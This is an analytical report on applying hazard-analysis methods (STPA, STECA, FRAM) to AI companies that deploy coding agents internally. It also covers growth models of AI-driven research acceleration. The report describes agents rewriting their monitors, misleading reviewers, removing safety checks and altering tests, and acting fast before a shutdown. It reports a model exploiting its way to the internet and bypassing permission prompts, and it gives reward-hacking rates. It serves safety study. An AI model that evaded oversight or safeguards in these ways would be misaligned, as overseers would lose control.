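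More control would have made this outcome worse, since the harm comes from the correction. The same could happen in a laboratory if a manager overruled an agent's safety measure without understanding it. But an agent might also ignore an order for bad reasons, and the two cases could look identical to the supervisor. In another pathway, the agent can predict which messages people will sample. It behaves well on those and misbehaves on the rest, so the supervisors think it is more reliable than it is.

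Barrett and colleagues set aside the problem of alignment. Their tables list misaligned goals and deception only as possible causes of a failure of control. The classification shows where a misaligned system could defeat its supervisors, but not how to give a system the right goals or how likely it is to have the wrong ones. They also don't discuss whether companies should train more capable systems, and they leave open whether the approach would work for superintelligence. They suggest that the analysis could still be worthwhile if no effective control structure is possible for some system, because designers might learn that they should not build the system.

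The tables are preliminary and cover only systems already in use. Barrett and colleagues say they have not fully addressed AI systems that improve themselves or change their own training. Carlucci and colleagues have since applied STPA and two other systems methods, STECA and FRAM, to an AI developer that uses coding agents.

### When the system builds its successor

STPA can represent at least part of the feedback loop. In the manager's example, the agent takes commands from the manager and gives commands to the training run, so it is both a controlled process and a controller. When the run ends, the new model takes the old agent's place in the diagram and directs the next run. The diagram may look the same, but the manager's process model came from working with the old agent, so it is out of date from the start unless the company tests the new agent before handing over the work.

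Analysts also have less information for explaining the agent's decisions. They can inspect the written rules of an automatic brake, but an AI agent learns its behaviour in training. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation of the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, notes that the usual steps map clearly onto engineered components but must be reinterpreted for trained neural networks.

A successor might also change the control structure itself. Agents that write a laboratory's code can rewrite its monitors, change who receives an alert or exempt some kinds of work from review. To include this in an STPA, the analyst treats the safeguards as something that people and agents control, and adds the commands that alter them. One unsafe control action would then be an agent raising the alert threshold while training its successor. The resulting constraint is that no agent may change the checks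 on its own successor without a person's approval. This constraint doesn't depend on how fast the loop runs.

But each change to the structure can make the rest of the analysis obsolete. If the laboratory produced a new agent every three months, an analysis that took five months, like the one at Google, would be out of date before it was finished. Later versions should take less time because, as Mylius points out, analysts can reuse much of their earlier work. They would still have to find out what had changed, which would be harder if agents made most of the changes.

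STPA can't show how the loop will behave over time, because a control structure is not a simulation. Leveson and Thomas describe the method as a worst-case analysis, in which an unsafe command stays on the list even if a safeguard would usually prevent the harm. The list can therefore include "reviewers miss a flaw that passes to the next model" without showing whether this happens once a year or a thousand times a day. STPA also can't show whether inherited flaws die out or spread, which depended on a numerical threshold in the stock-and-flow example, or whether a faster stop command would improve a laboratory's safety more than extra reviewers would. To answer such questions, a modeller would have to turn the commands and delays into a simulation and find numbers for them.

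### Does the result depend on the analyst?

Critics object that two analysts could apply STPA to the same laboratory and reach different results. Some evidence for this comes from CAST, a related method that uses STAMP to investigate past accidents. Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, compared the work of 30 expert analysts and found only weak to moderate agreement, though agreement was significantly higher with CAST than with two rival methods. STPA analysts might agree even less, because they have to imagine accidents that have not happened.

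Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best option available when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Critics can also audit the judgements, because every unsafe control action refers back to a hazard and every hazard to a loss. They can find the step that looks wrong and change it without starting again. For example, a reader can see that all the losses in Mylius's table are losses to the AI company, such as lost productivity or reputation, and can disagree with that choice. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add harm to others, such as damage to national security.

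An audit is better at finding wrong entries than missing ones. The four types help with missing entries because the analyst has to consider each type for every command, and an empty cell is easy to notice. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool in which a fixed program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type, and a language model fills in the content. With 25 commands, each belonging to one controller, the program always creates all 100 slots. But the user has to supply the list of commands. If the user doesn't know that the software managing the chips can restart a run, the program won't create slots for that command, and a reader who checks every entry may not notice the gap. A language model used to analyse other language models may also share their blind spots.

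A laboratory could estimate how many scenarios its analysis has missed by having two teams analyse the same system separately. If one team found 40 scenarios, the other found 30, and 20 appeared on both lists, the second team would have found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, there are about 60 in total, and the two teams together have found 50 of them. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same scenarios, which is likely if they had the same training or relied on the same description of the laboratory.

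## What does hazard analysis find in a laboratory that uses AI agents internally?

Two teams that use the same method may miss the same scenarios, so it can help to analyse one company with several methods. Carlucci and colleagues did this for an AI company whose staff use a coding agent. They used STECA to look for gaps in the company's published rules, STPA to find commands that could become unsafe, and FRAM to see how ordinary variation in people's work could weaken the safeguards without anything breaking.

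Carlucci and colleagues pieced together the hypothetical company from safety frameworks, risk reports and other public documents, many of them from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their results therefore describe what could go wrong at a company of this kind, not observed failures. They decided against estimating probabilities. Researchers have estimated them for cyberattacks, using decades of records about how attackers proceed, but there is no agreed list of the steps that lead to a loss of control, and no past catastrophe to count.

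### The company and its safeguards

The analysis covers the system within the company's boundary, which includes the agent, the developers who give it tasks, the people and software that check its code, the monitoring, and the policies that govern all of this. Carlucci and colleagues list six things the company's leaders would not want to lose: intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's code and infrastructure. They focus on intellectual property and human control, and consider the loss of human control the most distinctive to internal deployment. An agent that can edit code, influence training and help with monitoring could gradually erode that control.

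They also assume that the company already has reasonable safeguards:

- Security controls protect the model's weights, though only against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders.
- AI monitors scan the agent's sessions, other software filters and summarises what they flag, and a small team examines some of the results.
- People review code before it enters the shared codebase, and usually have to approve any command that is not on a list of permitted ones.
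- At least some agents work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach.
- Employees can report worrying behaviour, and a response team investigates.

These safeguards have known weaknesses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the sources for the analysis, describes cases in which the model used a series of exploits to reach the internet, and cases in which it simulated keystrokes to get past a permission prompt. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch the behaviour of misaligned models.

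Carlucci and colleagues identify eight hazards. For each, they write a constraint that should prevent it and another that applies if it happens anyway.

| Hazard | What the company must do if it happens |
|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task requires | Revoke the extra permissions before the agent uses them |
| AI-generated work goes into use without an effective independent check | Flag the work and stop it spreading until someone has verified it |
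| Only automated systems filter important monitoring data before a person sees them | Give that person the unfiltered data |
| Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy | Strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
| The agent gets a task beyond what the company has validated it for | Halt the task or supervise it much more closely |
| The agent acts faster than people can detect a problem and intervene | Slow the agent down or hold back its output |
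| The system under evaluation has influenced the tests, monitoring tools or training data | Set these aside until staff have rebuilt them from independent sources |
| Other systems depend on the agent so heavily that nobody can safely undo its work or shut it down | Restore that ability before the agent continues with anything that affects safety |

The company may already be in one of these states when the analysis starts. Its monitoring data pass through an AI monitor, an automatic filter and an automatic summary before they reach a person. Giving reviewers access to the original records would formally satisfy the constraint, but with thousands of flags a week, they would rarely have time to open them.

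The hazard of an agent that outpaces its overseers connects most directly to growth models.

### Rules without owners

Safety engineers usually analyse a system once they have a detailed design, when changes are expensive. In *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, Fleming and Leveson (2015) introduce STECA, a method for analysing a system while it is still a concept. At that stage there may be only a concept of operations, which describes in ordinary language how people will run the system. They cite an estimate that engineers make 70% to 80% of the decisions that affect safety during this stage.

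The analyst turns each passage of this document into part of a control structure like the one in STPA. The analyst then checks that someone with no conflicting goals is responsible for each safety constraint, that every controller has a way to act and gets feedback about the result, and that controllers affecting the same process don't give it contradictory commands.

Fleming and Leveson tried this on an American plan for air traffic control. Under the plan, controllers had to keep aircraft apart and also keep each one on its agreed path. These duties could conflict if an aircraft that had strayed returned to its path just as another was crossing that path. The analysis led to a requirement that keeping aircraft apart always comes first. A conventional early analysis of the same plan had given "human error" as a cause, which doesn't help a designer much. The comparison favours STECA, since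 its developers chose the examples.

AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their hypothetical company. They then worked in two passes, the first using only company documents and laws already in force to build a table of 21 control relationships. Each row should contain a controller, an action, the process it affects, and the feedback the controller gets. Where the documents had no information, they recorded a gap instead of guessing, except for practices so common that silence would not suggest their absence.

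In the second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with outside research, whistleblower accounts and investigative reporting. They marked each requirement as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it, or unknown to outsiders, and turned every unknown into a request for disclosure.

The first pass produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For safeguards such as monitoring and code review, the documents are fairly detailed, and the open questions are mostly about whether the safeguards are strong enough. For example, it is unclear whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of changes. The documents contain much less about governance. They identify nobody who carries out these four actions:

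- maintaining the policy on what the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and writing the summaries of it that California requires each quarter;
- pausing or restricting a model, or sending its work to a weaker but trusted one;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, which California requires within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

The documents also leave out who writes the rules that four of the safeguards enforce: access controls, the list of permitted commands, the sandbox, and the automated tests that protect security-relevant code. Suppose staff add one harmless-looking command to the permitted list each week. After a year, the agent can run 52 more commands without approval, and nobody has considered what it could do with all of them together. Code reviewers would miss the combined effect because they judge one change at a time.

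Carlucci and colleagues also argue that a senior safety executive can authorise a temporary deployment before a model's audit is complete, but that the documents identify nobody with the power to narrow a deployment. Their table partly contradicts this, because it gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment in scaling decisions. The gap seems narrower than they suggest. It is unclear who can pause a model that is already in use, which is the decision that matters most in an emergency.

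A gap in public documents is weak evidence of a gap inside a company, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. Every company may have someone in charge of pausing its models but not have published the fact. The paper also doesn't list the 50 findings individually or give the verdicts from the second pass, so readers can't tell how many of the requirements were supported or contradicted by outside evidence.

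### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduce the company to three controllers of its codebase: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or shut it down. The safety team can also shut it down, or replace its output with that of a trusted model. The agent writes code and runs commands.

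These controllers have seven control actions in total, from which the analysis derives 22 unsafe control actions. None involves a command that ends too soon or lasts too long. That omission is reasonable for a shutdown, but it misses cases such as an engineer restricting an agent's permissions and restoring them too early. The structure also has no pause command, although the STECA table includes one.

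In the main example, the hazard is that safeguards no longer match the model. A company might have designed its monitoring for an agent that edits a few files at a time, then given staff one that can coordinate changes across the whole codebase. The safety team shuts the new agent down only after it has produced harmful output. Carlucci and colleagues describe two causes of the delay. The team may recognise the danger but have to wait for the company's decision process, or the warning may reach the team late or not at all.

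The paper's appendix gives two more causes for the same late command. The warning may arrive on time but be buried in routine data, or automated systems may already have picked up the harmful code. The remedies differ. Authority to stop first and explain later would shorten a slow decision, but it wouldn't help if the warning never arrived. If harmful code spreads within seconds, even an immediate shutdown is too late, so the company would have to hold back the agent's output until someone had checked it.

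Barrett and colleagues also expect badly timed commands to be especially hard to prevent, because AI systems can work much faster than the people in charge of them. Carlucci and colleagues cite a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an interaction and human review, based on OpenAI's account of its monitoring. For long tasks, the delay between a harmful act and its review could be much greater. If an agent did something harmful one hour into an eight-hour session, and the monitor read the session only after it ended, review would begin seven and a half hours after the harmful act.

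In OpenAI's DNS incident of September 2026, most of the delay came after the monitor's warning. This points to a slow decision or a slow shutdown rather than missing feedback, so faster monitoring would not solve the whole problem.

In other scenarios, people give the right command in time but it still fails. An agent may have started other processes that keep running after its own shutdown, or the shutdown may work only if the agent cooperates. Stopping an agent that was working normally can also do damage, because engineers may then trust the safety team less and be slower to obey its next order. The analysis contains 35 types of scenario in all.

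### How ordinary work can weaken safeguards

FRAM starts from a different idea about accidents. Hollnagel (2018) argues in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* that things go right and go wrong in much the same way. People rarely have exactly the time, information or instructions they need, so they make approximate adjustments, which nearly always work. Occasionally, several small variations coincide and amplify each other, with a far larger effect than any of them would have had alone. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by analogy with small repeated pushes that make a physical system swing violently.

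To trace such effects, the analyst describes the work as a set of functions, which are activities that produce a result. A function can have up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it needs, the controls that guide it, and its timing. Two functions are coupled when the output of one is also an aspect of the other.

Hollnagel illustrates this with instant noodles. Pouring boiling water over the noodles produces the input that starts the waiting step, and reading the instructions tells the cook to wait two to three minutes. If the water is slightly too cool and the cook also waits slightly too short a time, the noodles may stay hard, though neither variation would have mattered alone.

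The model of the AI company has four main functions. A developer sets tasks and submits the results, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests control what enters the codebase, and monitors examine the agent's activity. Two background functions, which the analyst normally treats as steady, supply the computing infrastructure and the company's policies.

Most of these activities affect the decision to accept code, which depends on what the developer submits, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score. But monitoring happens after the session, so the score may arrive when the code is already in use.

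Carlucci and colleagues examine what could happen if several functions vary at once while each stays within acceptable limits. They describe four patterns and discard two others, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality problems.

#### Safeguards that drift together

Permission exceptions accumulate over months. Staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review rules stay the same while the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures, such as a wish to work faster and fatigue from false alarms, weaken all the safeguards. The company's policies also affect the developer, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors, so a lax policy can weaken all of them at once.

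Suppose, for example, that three independent safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes, so one in a thousand gets past all three. If one safeguard weakens until it misses 30%, three in a thousand get through. If all three weaken that much, 27 in a thousand do. Someone auditing the safeguards one at a time would see each error rate triple, but the risk to the company would have risen 27-fold. The increase would be even greater if the safeguards also began to miss the same changes.

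*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a similar process in aviation, called "practical drift", in which trade-offs between safety and performance that look harmless at first gradually use up a system's safety margins. Because the system still appears safe, an accident may be the first clear sign of the drift.

#### A new model with old safeguards

When a company replaces an agent's model, the agent's behaviour can change overnight, but staff tuned the monitors to the previous model. The risk is greatest if employees get the new model before the company finishes testing it.

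Faster research would make this mismatch more frequent. Suppose staff need a month to adjust the safeguards to each new model. With a new model every six months, the safeguards are out of date a sixth of the time. With one every two months, they are out of date half the time, and with one every month, they are always out of date. A growth model could estimate the time between models, and the company could measure how long the adjustment takes.

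#### A codebase full of the agent's own work

Coding agents read existing code before they write more, so their past work influences their future work. Carlucci and colleagues call the result codebase saturation. One turn of this feedback loop might go as follows:

1. A developer asks an agent to speed up a tool that loads training data. The agent wrongly concludes that the tool's check for approved data is redundant. It removes the check, changes the test that expected it, and explains that it has removed duplicated work.
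2. The developer sees that the tool is faster and submits the change.
3. The automated tests pass, because the agent has changed the relevant one. A reviewer finds the explanation sensible, and the new version enters the codebase.
4. A week later, another agent has to write a similar tool. It finds the new version in the codebase, takes it as a model, and leaves out the check as well.

The mistake is harder to catch the second time because the first reviewer could see a deleted line, while the next one sees a new tool that passes its tests and looks like the existing code. Each tool that lacks the check makes leaving it out look more normal, so the feedback is reinforcing. A reviewer who restored the check in both places would break the loop.

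This loop needs no new model, so it can repeat many times between model generations, whereas flaws in the earlier stock-and-flow example spread only once per generation. The codebase could also change quickly. If agents write 90% of new code, the codebase doubles in a year and nobody deletes any code, agents will have written at least 45% of it by the end of the year. But neither figure measures how often an agent's mistakes spread, and Carlucci and colleagues have no data on that.

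The FRAM model doesn't include training a successor. An analyst could add this as a function that takes in the codebase and produces the next agent. The missing check would then affect the agents in two ways. Agents would copy the omission within days, and within months the company might train the next model on data that nobody had approved. This would connect the hazard analysis to recursive self-improvement, although the analyst would still need to quantify each effect.

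#### Reviewers who read the explanation first

An agent usually submits its code with an explanation, which the reviewer reads before or alongside the code. Carlucci and colleagues worry that the reviewer then checks whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently. They argue that this affects even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The agent may mislead the reviewer without being dishonest, for example by sincerely describing a necessary check as redundant.

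*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about descriptions that look detailed and authoritative. If an AI tool links a code change to the wrong problem report and the change's author accepts the link without checking, later tools may summarise the change wrongly and choose a reviewer with the wrong expertise.

Evidence from ordinary software development is mixed. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most initially trust AI-written changes less than human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code, but the study of 802 developers found no increase in rounds. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on GitHub, a site where developers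 share code, received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place.

None of this tests whether explanations mislead reviewers. Even a distrustful reviewer may look for faults only where the explanation directs attention. A laboratory could test for this by planting flaws in code changes. Half the reviewers would see the explanation at the start, and the other half only after recording their own judgement. If the second group found more of the flaws, the laboratory would have evidence of the problem and could reduce it simply by showing explanations later.

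### How much weight the findings can bear

Relying on public documents suits STECA, which is meant for written descriptions. It suits STPA less, because STPA teams normally consult a system's designers, managers and operators, as *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) notes. It suits FRAM least, because Hollnagel intends FRAM mainly for work as people actually do it, which can differ from work as managers imagine it. Carlucci and colleagues could model only the work as imagined. The patterns in their FRAM model follow from how its functions depend on each other, but nobody has confirmed that these patterns occur in a real laboratory.

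The analysis also doesn't rank the hazards. A ranking would require records of how often incidents happen and how much damage they do, and Carlucci and colleagues think estimates from public information would look more precise than they are. This is a sensible choice, but it means a company with limited staff can't tell from the analysis which of the eight hazards to address first.

Language models helped with all three methods. One generated about 250 loss scenarios for STPA, and a separate instance grouped them into the 35 types. A model also suggested couplings and possible patterns for FRAM. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this could have skewed which scenarios they considered, so they describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

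FRAM has a more basic limit when the worker is an AI agent. It assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and that nobody is working against the controls. A scheming agent would break this assumption. It could write explanations that mislead reviewers, or wait until monitoring had weakened. The four patterns don't require such an agent, but they would all make its task easier. STPA can include deliberate evasion as a cause, and in one of the 35 types, an agent acts quickly when it detects that a shutdown is coming.

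FRAM analysts also usually assume that technology varies less than people do. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop this assumption because a coding agent operates at machine speed but its work can vary as much as a person's. They suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for such systems.

### What companies could disclose

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that AI companies apply these methods to their internal deployments, where they can use real data. They suggest starting with STECA to find what is missing from the stated rules, continuing with STPA, and finishing with FRAM. Their study ran the three in parallel, so it did not test this order.

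The recommendations for regulators distinguish two kinds of information. The first is the company's structure, including who may pause a model, who writes the access rules, and what feedback these people receive. A company can describe this once and update it when something changes. Laws in California and the European Union already require companies to publish safety frameworks, but the STECA results suggest that these frameworks omit much of this information.

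To detect gradual weakening, a regulator would need measurements at regular intervals. Current AI rules generally don't require these. Carlucci and colleagues suggest several.

| Measurement | What a change could reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of agent activity that the monitors cover | Agents doing more work where nobody is watching |
| Time from an alert to an intervention | Overseers falling behind the agents |
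| Agents' code changes compared with reviewers' capacity | Review turning into a formality |
| Quality of a sample of reviews | Reviewers missing more, even if they approve changes on time |
| Number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules | Temporary exceptions becoming permanent |

Some of these measurements could help an attacker, for example by showing where monitoring is thin. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only combined or redacted figures and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. METR's examination of Anthropic worked similarly, and the public has to rely on METR's judgement of the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Outsiders could also check little for themselves under the proposal, so its value would depend on whether the auditor was independent and could publish an unfavourable conclusion.

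## Which assumptions decide the conclusions, and can they be tested?

An auditor with full access to a laboratory could replace many guesses with measurements. Some disagreements would remain, because the models make different assumptions about how research works and how agents and their supervisors behave.

### Assumptions about research

Growth models usually treat capability as a single number, so in them an AI system that gets better at AI research gets better at everything else too. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagreed about how far research skills would carry over to other work. This depends partly on how much data a system needs to learn a new task, and partly on whether it can practise in simulation or must run real experiments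 one after another. If systems learn new tasks slowly, governments would have some time to respond before automated research had large effects elsewhere.

The single number also doesn't distinguish an agent's skill at research from its skill at evading monitors, which could grow at different rates. If research skill grows faster, a laboratory could speed up a good deal while its monitors still worked. The difference matters for control because faster growth in evasion skill could make the monitors fail without anything unusual appearing in the growth model.

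Most growth models also keep their elasticities fixed or change them along a path the modeller chooses. Past data can't confirm either choice. Suppose the last three doublings of algorithmic efficiency took 10, 9 and 8.1 months. With fixed elasticities, the next would take about 7.3 months. If researchers have just used up the easy improvements, it might take 12. Both outcomes are consistent with the past data, but progress keeps accelerating only in the first.

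A third assumption is that AI can replace people in all research work. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The limit is lower if automation keeps revealing new work that only people can do, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie". If the new work amounts to 5% of the original total, research becomes less than seven times as fast.

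This assumption affects control as well as speed. As long as some of the work needs people, they stay in the process and see at least part of what happens. Once AI can do all of the work, people stay only if the company or the law requires it.

AI researchers might also be unable to make up for a lack of experiments. The dispute over computing power is about whether they can. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that if the world's most brilliant people all worked at one company with a hundredth of its current computing power, they would probably make less progress than the company makes today.

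### Assumptions about agents and their supervisors

None of the models derives the chance that an agent is misaligned. Apollo Research's threat map assumes a scheming system, and Eicher's simulation starts with a chosen share of deceptive beliefs. If a laboratory's safeguards would miss a misaligned agent 20% of the time, the risk that the next agent is misaligned and gets through is 10% when the chance of misalignment is 50%, but 0.2% when that chance is 1%. This fiftyfold difference comes entirely from a number the modeller has to supply. Other loss scenarios, such as a manager relying on an outdated test result, don't require misalignment, so they remain a concern even for someone who thinks it unlikely.

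Many calculations also treat agents as independent. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of doing something that staff must deal with urgently, and staff can handle ten such cases a day. If the agents act independently, staff face an average of one case a day, and more than ten on only about one day in 100 million. If the agents all act together or not at all, the average is the same, but about once every three years staff face 1,000 cases in one day. Staff who can easily handle the average could therefore be overwhelmed when agents act together.

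Hazard analyses based on public documents assume that controllers behave as the documents describe. According to Pistillo and colleagues, staff who receive an alert should quickly establish that it is false or pause the agent within 30 minutes. In the DNS incident, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run, so an analyst who used the 30-minute figure would have underestimated the time by a factor of five. Software controllers can also behave differently from their documentation. Anthropic acknowledges that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring".

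The last assumption is that people's role stays the same as the pressure to speed up grows. Suppose a manager's approval takes one day of a ten-day research cycle. Dropping it would shorten the cycle by 10%. If AI cuts the other nine days to one, dropping it would halve the cycle. A company could also keep the approval but let the manager accept whatever the agents propose. Pistillo and colleagues add that slow reviews may push companies to let AI agents resolve alerts themselves. The control diagram might still show the manager in charge of stopping an agent, although another agent now usually makes that decision.

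### Uncertain numbers and uncertain equations

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model, such as an elasticity or the time a review takes. Structural uncertainty is about the form of the model, including which factors it contains and how they affect each other. In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies the numbers or the structure to see which changes affect the result.

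Varying one number at a time is simple but can miss combinations that change the conclusion. In the elasticity model, suppose the self-loop has a strength of 0.4 and the two links in the loop through capability have strengths of 0.8 and 0.6. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.88, which is below the threshold of one. Raising only the first link to 0.9 gives 0.94, and raising only the second to 0.7 gives 0.96. Either change alone leaves the total below one, but together they raise it to 1.03, and progress accelerates.

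A Monte Carlo simulation can vary all the numbers in a model together, but every run uses the same equations. If the model leaves out reviewers, for example, more runs can't show what happens when reviewers fall behind. To examine structural uncertainty, the modeller has to build several versions of the model and compare their results, as Davidson and Houlden did for a few features of their model.

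METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up varies with the structure of the analysis. Its 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, excludes uncertainty about how to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that the Anthropic estimate may be higher because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

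The speed-up is a ratio, so it also depends on the comparison period. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. The index could also exaggerate real improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3, meaning that a year of research would achieve about 16 months or three years of progress at the earlier pace.

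### Can new data settle the disagreement?

The assumptions that decide the conclusions may not be testable, according to Toner and colleagues. Most of the workshop participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to AI systems far more capable than people or slower progress that levels off earlier. Each group could explain why evidence against its view was only temporary.

For example, models at the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer, and predict a sudden improvement once developers fixed it. Both sides can also explain a rise in the share of research tasks that AI can do. Those who expect fast progress see it as the start of an explosion. Those who expect slow progress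 think AI is taking over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so it will reach the difficult ones sooner and then stall.

Neither response is unreasonable, since bottlenecks sometimes disappear and easy tasks run out. But a view that can be adjusted to fit any result makes no testable prediction. Forecasters could agree in advance on what would count against each of the four models of automation that Toner and colleagues describe. The last column of the table lists some possibilities.

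| Model of automation | What happens to progress | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more and more research, and the gains compound | AI does most of the research, but each doubling of capability takes longer than the last |
| Fizzle | AI takes over the research, but capability levels off early | Doublings keep getting faster after AI has taken over most of the research |
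| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole process | AI takes over these tasks |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be fast, but people keep finding new work that only they can do | People stop finding such work |

The first two models are the hardest to tell apart early on, because both begin with a rising share of automated work. Evidence that distinguishes them may not appear until most of the research is automated, which is late for a government that wants to prepare. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and then to setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two.

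The reaction to METR's report suggests that data can change some minds. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, a contributor to the CSET report, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward by years. Naam still argued that benchmarks overstate progress on real work. The new data changed views about the current pace more than about whether a bottleneck lies ahead, which is roughly what we would expect from the workshop's finding.

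### What happens when AI runs the research?

Growth models that start from full automation assume that AI can do every part of research. Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to this assumption in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave the research questions from two unpublished papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

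This fits the view that AI can carry out experiments before it has the judgement to produce good research. However, two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be strict judges of another attempt at their own question. Both companies have since released stronger models. The result is good evidence that mid-2026 agents could not replace researchers, but weak evidence about when later agents will.

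*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, from September, tests a narrower part of the loop. The experiment kept the models fixed and let AI rewrite the code around them, which determines how an agent searches for solutions, remembers earlier attempts and checks its work.

An outer agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed a change to an inner agent's code. The inner agent, running on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, then worked on AI research tasks with a fixed budget. The system graded the inner agent's solutions on data hidden from that agent. If the new version beat the best earlier grade, it became the starting point for the next change.

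Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 changes and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. The researchers work for Weco AI, which makes that agent.

The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If every version were equally good and the grades differed only by chance, 99 changes would set about four new records on average. The run set seven, and two repeat runs set four and two. Tests that played no part in the selection are better evidence. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any task used for selection.

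The experiment also bears on the assumption that agents behave worse with each generation. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking (raising a score without doing the intended job) fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. So choosing agents by their scores doesn't have to favour cheating, at least when the scores come from hidden data. But 32% would still be far too high for unsupervised research.

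For self-sustaining acceleration, a better agent would also have to be better at improving agents. The experiment tested this by giving one of the improved agents the outer agent's job. The improved agent produced further accepted changes, but the results were too noisy, and repeat runs too expensive, to tell whether it did the job better than the human-built agent. The experiment therefore demonstrates self-improvement, but not that the improvement accelerates. It also leaves out training a new model, the slowest and most expensive part of the loop.

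### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold Anthropic's safety policy sets for AI-driven acceleration. It is met only if the company makes two years' progress in one, compared with a baseline that excludes significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

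Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. In September, the company still held that AI had not caused a sustained doubling, but the estimates were getting closer to two. According to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5 in September, and a later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. METR gave a figure of 1.9 on 5 November.

On 10 November, Anthropic told American regulators in a filing that it had met the threshold. The filing supersedes the September finding and the statement by Pistillo and colleagues that the company might soon meet the threshold. But Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.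 Both documents can be right, since the system card covers a single model and the filing relies on a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

Anthropic may also have been late to recognise the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculates a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. If it had, almost four months passed before the filing, long enough to make as much progress as in nearly eight months at the old pace.

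In hazard analysis, this would be a case of late feedback. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend decides using outdated information. Anthropic has acknowledged in its filings that it identified an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. Acting on forecasts avoids the delay, but outsiders then have to trust predictions they can't check.

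The claim that AI caused the speed-up is harder to test than the speed-up itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises part of METR's reasoning as being that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but don't explain why it has lasted. This argument by elimination depends on METR having considered every alternative, and Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence.

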